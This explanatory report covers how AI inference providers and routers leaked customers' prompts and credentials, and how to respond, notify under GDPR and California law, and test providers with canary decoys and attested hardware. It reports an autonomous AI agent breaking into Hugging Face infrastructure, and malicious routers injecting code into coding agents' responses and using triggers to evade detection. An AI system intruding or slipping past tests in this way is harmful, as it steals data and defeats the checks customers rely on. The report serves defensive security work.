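The first step is to revoke the credential that gave the thief access. If it was leaked in a public commit, reverting the commit is not enough, because the credential stays in the project's history and anyone who copied it still has it. The provider also has to check what else the credential gave access to. In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and accessed several service credentials and some internal datasets. In such a case, replacing only the first stolen credential would leave the intruder with the others.

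At the same time, the provider should copy the store's access logs before they expire, because they show which files the intruder downloaded and when. If another company hosts the store, as one did for Together AI, the provider has to ask that company for its logs at once. If there are no logs, the provider has to assume that the intruder took everything the credential could open.

When an intruder watches live requests, there is no list of stolen files to show what was taken. NEAR AI confirmed some losses precisely, such as the account details of about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 hosted agents. It did not confirm which requests the intruder saw on November 8. It is safest to warn every customer whose traffic passed through the server that day, including those with zero data retention (ZDR). At two of the breached providers in Moore's study, the stolen requests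 included some marked for ZDR.

The provider then has to match each stolen prompt to an account. That can be difficult if the provider removed account names from its samples to protect customers, especially months later, when the ordinary log has expired. Billing records can help because providers keep them longer. If only one account sent a request to Kimi K2.6 at 14:03:22 on July 8 with 41,382 input tokens, a sample with that time and length came from that account. Notion must have had some way to match its unlabelled transcripts, since it offered affected customers their own data.

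### Finding the credentials in the stolen prompts

The provider can run the scanners described in "Finding credentials in prompts" over the stolen prompts and responses. Suppose the thief took 100,000 prompts, 0.1% of them contain a credential, and the scanner finds 98% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the prompts without one. It would find 98 of the 100 prompts with credentials and raise 999 false alarms. A reviewer spending a minute on each of the 1,097 alerts would need about 18 hours.

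That is quick enough for a second message to customers but too slow for the first, because a thief can test every candidate credential automatically and does not care about false alarms. The provider should therefore write to all affected accounts as soon as it identifies them, then write again to those whose prompts contained a credential.

Customers can find passwords that the provider's scanner misses, such as `sunflower`, because they know what to search for. Notion emailed affected customers instructions for retrieving and reviewing their data inside their own workspace, which is much safer than emailing the transcripts.

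### What the law requires

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay, even if it thinks the breach is minor. The controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and may send the details in stages. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

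Under an exception in Article 34, the controller need not tell people if it has since taken measures that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If Keller's employer replaces the stolen password and nobody used the old one, according to its logs, the password no longer poses a high risk. The rest of the prompt still may, for example if it contained health data.

The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. Notion is normally the processor for a business customer, and Fireworks its subprocessor. That customer's 72 hours to notify its regulator would thus have started on November 9. The regulator might have heard as late as November 12, ten days after Fireworks first contacted Notion, even if each company had met its own deadline.

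Together AI's position is probably different, since it was likely the controller of its own test samples. Wherever the GDPR applied, the company itself would have had to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the theft. It would also have had to notify people at high risk, many of whom it could not identify. Article 34 allows a public announcement instead if individual notices would take disproportionate effort. Whether the notice of November 21 came in time depends on when the company learned of the theft.

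California Civil Code section 1798.82 also requires a business that holds personal information it does not own to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. The owner must then notify the affected California residents. Like the state's security statute, the section covers a username or email address together with its password. If the breach exposed only such logins, the notice can be electronic and must tell people to change the password. If the password belongs to an email account, the business may not send the notice to that address, because the thief might read it.

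Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the California law has required businesses to notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. The law previously set no specific number of days. A business may take longer if the police need the delay, or if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. A business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the attorney general within 15 days.

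Europe may loosen its breach notification rules. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require controllers to notify regulators only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so. The 72-hour rule applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

| What the thief copied from the provider | Notice under the GDPR | Notice under section 1798.82 |
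|---|---|---|
| The login `maria.keller` and its password | Provider tells the employer | Provider tells the employer, if Keller lives in California and the password opens an online account |
| The `app` password, in a session with colleagues' email addresses | Provider tells the company, because of the addresses | None |
| The `app` password or a machine key, with no personal data | None | None |
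| The company's customer records, which the thief copied later with the `app` password | The company notifies its regulator, and its customers if the risk is high | Depends on what the records contain |

In the second row, the company learns about its password only because the prompt also contained email addresses. In the third row, nobody has to tell the company anything, although the password might open the same database. The law applies again in the fourth row, but by then the thief has copied the records and a warning can no longer prevent the theft.

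A few other rules narrow this gap slightly. A provider that counts as a cloud service under the NIS2 directive must give national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but its duty to inform customers is narrower. FTC staff wrote in 2022 that a company that fails to disclose a breach may in some cases violate section 5 even if no notification statute applies, though this was only a staff opinion.

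For a machine key, the customer therefore has to rely on its contract, and OpenAI promises notice only of personal data breaches in its standard terms. A customer that can negotiate should ask the provider to report any unauthorised access to customer content, personal or not, within a fixed time such as 24 hours. The contract should also require the provider to impose the same deadline on its subprocessors. Otherwise, the provider's 24 hours might start only after a hosting subprocessor has spent a week on its own investigation.

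### What a useful notice contains

The GDPR asks for the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken. A security engineer who has to rotate keys needs more specific information:

- The account, project and API key that sent the requests, with the key identified by its last few characters.
- The first and last time of the stolen requests, with the time zone.
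- The models and services involved.
- Whether the copy includes responses, tool results and earlier conversation.
- The types of credentials found and the files they came from, without their values, and a warning that the search may have missed some.
- Whether the thief tested any credentials, and the network addresses used, so that the owner can search its own logs.
- Which keys to rotate first, and a safe way for the customer to see its own stolen prompts.
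- What the provider does not know yet, and when it will write again.

For the `.env` example, the central part of the notice might read: "Someone copied 37 requests that your project `billing-tests` sent on July 8 between 14:03 and 15:10 UTC. They contain an Amazon access key and at least one password from a file named `.env`. Replace all of these credentials today." An engineer could act on that without reading the rest of the notice.

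OpenAI's notice about a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, listed the exposed fields, such as approximate location, browser and user ID. Such a list works for a table with fixed fields, but a prompt can contain anything, so a provider that writes only "prompts and responses" tells customers very little. Together AI named the three models and the main dates, which at least let customers check whether they had used those models at the time. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* also describes clear advice from Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models. After MiniMax disclosed that its security system had opened links from prompts, Atlas Cloud told users of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, and to check both prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private web addresses.

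OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers in November after Moore's findings and said it had notified potentially affected customers. By December 1 it had not publicly named the providers. A developer who did not receive the notice could not tell from the announcement alone which keys to replace.

Criminals send fake breach notices, so the provider should ask customers to log in through the usual address instead of a link in the email.

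### Rotating the keys and deleting the copies

A provider can revoke only the keys it issued. NEAR AI did so for the two customers whose keys its logs had exposed. Customers have to replace all other exposed keys themselves, and they may need to warn others. For example, a contractor has to tell the client whose password its agent sent, and an application's maker has to tell its users.

The owner should create a new key, switch the programs over to it, disable the old key, and delete it once nothing has broken. Amazon allows each user two access keys at a time, so this can be done without an interruption. The owner should then search the cloud logs for everything the old key did since the date of the stolen prompt. A thief may have used it to create another user or key, which would still work after the old key is deleted. Temporary sessions opened with the old key can also outlast it. For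 the database password, the owner should check the database's own log, if the company kept one.

Deletion should come last because investigators need the data. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks' system on November 4, two days before it learned that customer data might be involved. This removed the data from a system Notion no longer trusted, but it could have destroyed the only record of what the thief had seen. Fireworks still gave Notion the affected dataset on November 8, so a copy presumably survived. A provider should move one copy into a sealed store for the investigation and any lawsuit, then delete the rest.

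Together AI understands that the stolen samples have been deleted and has no reason to believe that the intruder passed them on. Neither statement justifies keeping an old key, since nobody can check every copy the intruder might have made.

The company is also moving to short-lived or narrowly limited credentials, checking every proposed code change for credentials, revising how its staff use coding agents, and making ZDR the default for new accounts. Existing customers with storage turned on have to switch it off themselves. According to Together AI's *Zero data retention*, ZDR covers only later requests, so these customers also have to delete older data in their settings or ask the privacy team to delete it. Files they uploaded for batches or fine-tuning stay until they delete them separately.

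Faisal lists four changes, but none sets an expiry date for test samples. If the company had deleted its July samples after 30 days, anyone who opened the repository from mid-August on would have found nothing. ZDR by default will reduce the number of prompts available for sampling, but prompts from customers who keep storage on can still end up in a test set, so test sets need their own deletion dates.

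## Testing whether a provider keeps its promises

Customers get the same answers from an API with or without zero data retention (ZDR), and they cannot see the machines that hold the provider's logs and backups. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the responses of 20 relays, also called routers, with those of the official APIs. They found inflated token counts and tool calls that the request had forbidden. But they note that a relay can store a conversation and still answer correctly, so such comparisons cannot establish whether it deletes messages.

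Customers therefore need other evidence, and each kind has its own gap:

| Way to check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | The provider's controls worked in the cases the auditor sampled | Systems outside the report's scope |
| Inspection under the contract | What a store contained on the day of the visit | Stores that the provider does not mention |
| Canary credentials | Somebody read a particular prompt and used what was in it | Storage and reading that nobody acts on |
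| Attested hardware | Which program handled the prompt | Whether that program is harmless, and where the text goes next |

### Audit reports and inspections

American business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes after examining the provider's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The provider decides which systems the report describes. Security is the only compulsory topic, so a report may omit confidentiality, which includes disposing of confidential data. A customer who cares about the database password in a log should check that the report covers confidentiality, the abuse-monitoring log and the backups, and whether it leaves out the provider's hosting companies, as many reports do.

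Auditors test samples, so they can miss failures. If a daily deletion job fails on 10 days of the year, an auditor who examines 25 of the 365 runs has about a 49% chance of missing every failure. Audit reports also cover a past period, so a report on a period that ended in May would not include the test samples that Together AI's engineers took in June and July.

For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to allow inspections by the controller or its chosen auditor. Banks and insurers in the EU have wider inspection rights under DORA if the service supports a critical function. Providers tend to offer their audit reports first, and few small customers can afford an on-site inspection. Even regulators can struggle to inspect a provider. OpenAI refused the Canadian privacy commissioners access to its systems.

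A customer can ask for a specific test, which is easier to get and more informative than a general tour. The customer sends a prompt containing a random marker, waits until the retention period ends, and then watches the provider's staff search the log, the review queue and a restored backup for the marker. The search will not find a copy that an engineer put somewhere else.

### The Dragos study

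Canary credentials are decoys that can be used to test a provider without its cooperation. From July to November 2026, Moore's team at Dragos sent two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore is the company's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a tool for testing whether systems can be broken into. The decoys included Amazon cloud keys, web links and passwords. The keys worked but gave access only to empty accounts.

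The team found intruders at three or more hosting companies, with the earliest intrusion dating from mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the largest case, in which thieves took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The thieves almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that the providers were handling at the time.

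Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The intruder was therefore reading traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The thieves made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon with the decoy keys. They listed storage, searched Amazon's service for storing secrets, and tried to create their own users and switch on AI models. On November 1, the intruder in the largest breach also began using ARTEX, an AI tool for attacking computer systems. Thieves would have used the cloud key in the developer's `.env` file the same way, but the account it opens, unlike the decoy accounts, has something to steal.

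**Resellers.** Some routers use open marketplaces, where sellers can read the requests they receive without breaking in. Some sellers offered models at low prices and logged the requests. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they opened the secret links in a browser and typed the passwords into Dragos's test servers by hand. Dragos also warns that some of the low-priced capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

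**Ignored privacy settings.** One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds. There is no sign that these marks protected anything, though the share may be higher because the marked requests took different routes, not because the marks attracted attention. The lab's systems also opened links from requests sent to American companies that resell its models. A large American provider opened a link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service.

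Dragos has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security monitoring, threat intelligence and incident response, and it argues in the title of its post that readers' AI supply chain "needs canaries". It also does not name the providers, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same companies. Still, others have confirmed important parts of the account. Together AI disclosed that a thief had tested five of Moore's decoys, and MiniMax admitted opening links.

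The evidence also varies in strength. A login with a secret Amazon key is hard to explain innocently, although a scanner that checks whether keys work would also log in. Security software routinely opens links to look for malware, so a visit to a link shows that a machine extracted it from the prompt, but not that a person read the rest.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

Dragos published the study on November 19. Three days later, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offer of one model. Some of the 125 belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

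Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter links to incident reports from Together AI, Phala and Novita in its notice but does not say that it removed any of those providers. Phala reported that an intruder had taken over a server running without its full protections and could have read requests to a DeepSeek model between October 21 and November 8. Novita reported that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API, although the customers had chosen Novita as the host.

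A customer who sets `provider.zdr` to true gets only endpoints that OpenRouter lists as ZDR. The 125 withdrawals show that this setting is only as reliable as the list. OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continually, check network paths for undisclosed forwarding, and require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint. It has not defined those assurances, which could range from a signed letter to a month of canary tests.

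*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* describes two other settings that customers may confuse with ZDR. Changing `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny` excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them.

OpenRouter emailed users of MiniMax models that a third party might have read their prompts and the answers, and advised them to replace their keys. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that somebody had opened a researcher's test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

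MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. These requests included some that OpenRouter had reported as ZDR. MiniMax turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It said it had recorded only links and network addresses and had found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

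This explanation fits most of the visits, but a provider that stores links from ZDR requests for days has still kept part of the prompt. A link can itself be a secret. Anyone with a document-sharing link may be able to open the document, and software that opens a single-use login link may use it up.

MiniMax's account does not cover everything the researchers saw. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) reports that Reuters published Dragos's findings about the company on November 26, and The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) summarises them. One secret link later turned up in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app made by ByteDance. Cornelißen reports a delay of 24 days and says that six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. A security scanner would not normally post links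 in a company chat. Many companies use Feishu, so we cannot tell from the app who was in the chat.

The automatic visits stopped on October 22, a month before MiniMax's notice. After that, the researchers saw attempts to download private code collections that their prompts had mentioned. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or on these attempts. Someone, not just the security system, may therefore have had access to parts of the prompts, but the evidence does not show who, or whether they were at MiniMax.

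### Routers that steal or alter requests

Dragos's method also works on routers. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) tested 428 of them. The researchers bought access to 28 on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Seventeen routers (4%) touched Amazon canary credentials that the researchers had planted. Nine (2%), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had put in a prompt.

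These percentages describe the cheapest end of the market and can't be used to estimate the rate among established companies, whose customers can at least sue them. They do show that a router that steals working credentials can be free to use, since it needs no other income.

Liu and colleagues also showed how an honest router can expose its customers. Some routers send requests through keys or servers found on the internet. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They then set up poorly secured decoy servers, which handled 2 billion billed tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and contained 99 credentials.

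Unlike the counts in "How a secret reaches a model provider and where copies remain", this figure comes from coding agents' live traffic. If each credential came from a different session, 22.5% of the sessions contained one, roughly 50 times the rate in the CAI logs. But one session can hold dozens of credentials, and people whose agents use unknown relays are hardly typical, so the rate for ordinary customers could be much lower. In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A malicious router could have taken over those users' machines by adding one command to a response.

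Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in the 3,332 responses they screened, but this does not contradict the earlier study. If 2% of routers insert code, a sample of 20 would include none about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent short, separate requests, while some malicious routers act only after a certain number of requests or when a request includes a particular tool or keyword. Liu and colleagues caught two routers using such triggers to avoid detection.

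Routers also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison after 11 to 18 days, 7 of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag for behaving differently from the official service. Four relays returned forbidden tool calls in the first round, and none did in the second. A router that passes a test may therefore fail it weeks later.

### Designing a canary test

A customer can run a small version of the Dragos study on the route it uses. Suppose the company sends 3,000 prompts through its usual router, each with a different decoy, and nobody uses any of them. If every decoy has the same independent chance *p* of being used, the chance of seeing no use at all is

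(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0998%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate of misuse is below about 0.1%. For any large test without a hit, dividing 3 by the number of decoys gives nearly the same limit. With 300 decoys the limit is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%.

Even with a limit of 0.1%, if the company sends 50,000 requests a month, thieves could be using the contents of up to 50 of them. A single hit shows that somebody read the prompt, so the company should rotate every credential it has sent along that route without waiting for a second hit.

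#### Thefts that come in bursts

The formula assumes that thefts are independent, but the thieves in the largest Dragos breach took everything during short periods. Suppose a thief copies all traffic for three separate hours in a 30-day month. The company could schedule its 3,000 decoys in several ways:

| Schedule | Chance that the thief copies at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 in one hour | About 0.4% |
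| 100 in one randomly chosen hour each day | About 12% |
| One every 14.4 minutes, day and night | 100%, with at least 12 copied |

The formula gives the same 0.1% limit for all three schedules, but that limit is correct only for the last. With one batch a day, the 100 decoys in each batch succeed or fail together, so the company has 30 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the correct limit is about 9.5%. Small random delays between the prompts keep the schedule from becoming recognisable.

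Spreading the decoys over several routes makes the test of each one weaker. If Dragos divided its two million prompts evenly among the roughly 2,000 routes it traced, each got about 1,000, or seven or eight a day. That is enough to catch a thief who copies traffic for a day but could easily miss one who does so for an hour, so the three breaches are a minimum.

#### Thieves who read without using

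A decoy raises an alarm only if somebody uses it. If thieves try one in ten of the keys they steal, a limit of 0.1% on use becomes a limit of 1% on theft. In the three-hour example, the thief would hold at least 12 decoys, and the chance of at least one alarm would be about 72%.

A competitor looking for business plans, an engineer copying prompts into a test set, or a pipeline adding them to training data has no reason to try a cloud key, so none of them would set off an alarm. A test that sets off no alarm is therefore reasonable evidence against credential thieves but almost no evidence that the provider honours ZDR. A careful thief may also recognise the bait, because anyone can work out an Amazon account number from a key ID without using the key, and then skip accounts that belong to known decoy services. The company should use ordinary-looking accounts of its own, with nothing in them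 and no connection to its real systems.

Timing can reveal some storage. If somebody opens a link 40 hours after the request, that person or a system must have kept the link for 40 hours. The company has to keep watching long after it sends the last decoy, as Dragos's experience shows:

| Decoy | Delay before somebody used it |
|---|---|
| Amazon keys from the largest breach | Hours, for some of them |
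| Links sent to MiniMax's models | 40 to 130 hours |
| The link in the Feishu chat | 24 days |
| A link sent to an American provider's search service | More than two months |

#### Finding out who leaked

When a decoy key sets off an alarm, the customer can tell which request contained it but not who leaked it, because everyone along the route had that request, including the customer. The customer should create some extra decoys, store them beside the others and never send them. If one of those sets off an alarm, the leak is on the customer's side. The customer should also use one spare key itself to check that the alarm works.

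To distinguish the router's behaviour from the model provider's, the company can send one set of decoys through the router and another directly to the provider. If only the routed set gets hits, that points to the router or a company behind it. To test a privacy setting, the company can mark half of the prompts as ZDR and compare the two halves. The prompts should look like the company's normal traffic, such as a coding session with a `.env` file, and come from an ordinary account, because a router that recognises a tester can behave well during the test.

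Providers can run a more precise version of this test internally. If a provider puts a different decoy in its abuse-monitoring log, its review queue, each test set and each backup, a hit shows which store leaked. These decoys would not have detected the intruder at the entrance of the breached provider, so a provider also needs to send itself decoys through its public API.

### What attested hardware can prove

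Canaries detect a thief after the theft. Attested hardware lets the customer check the software before sending anything. It relies on an enclave, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read. Xie and colleagues used one to build AEGIS, a router that cannot read the requests it forwards. A request passes through it in five steps:

1. The router's operator loads a small program into the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
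2. Software on the customer's machine contacts the enclave, which returns a signed document. The document contains the measurement and the enclave's encryption key, and the signature traces back to the maker of the hardware platform.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published source code. If they differ, it sends nothing.
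4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave passes the text unchanged to a model provider on a list that is part of the measured program.

The rest of the router still handles accounts and billing but receives only token counts, status codes and timings. Because the list of destinations is fixed, the operator cannot secretly forward requests to a marketplace, as one router in the Dragos study did. Some earlier routers also used enclaves, but according to Xie and colleagues, those routers let the customer check the enclave only after it had received the prompt.

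In tests, the researchers' attacks stole secrets and altered commands on an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked them all and added about six milliseconds per request. The code that handles plain text is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to review. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This was a small test with faults the researchers chose themselves, and an attacker would try to hide faults better.

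The signed document proves only which program is running, so somebody still has to read the source code to check that the program is safe and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. The paper's guarantees don't cover attacks on the hardware itself, such as measuring its power use. The operator can also see the length and timing of each request, which may reveal that a developer is in a long coding session but not the password in it.

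A larger gap is that AEGIS seals only the router. The model provider receives the prompt as plain text, and Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. An enclave at the router would have stopped the resellers who read requests through their own logs, but it would not have helped at the three hosting companies that were breached.

The operator also chooses which of its provider accounts to send the request through. If that account does not have ZDR, the provider may log the prompt. Some providers let account owners browse stored requests, as Google does in its developer logs. Unless the customer can verify the account's settings, the operator might then use the provider's console to read prompts that the enclave hid from it.

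Running the model itself in protected hardware would close much of this gap, and some providers already sell this service. The customer's software has to check every server it connects to, because a valid document from one machine proves nothing about another. The check also cannot rule out a flaw in the approved program, like the one that let the intruder into NEAR AI's server.
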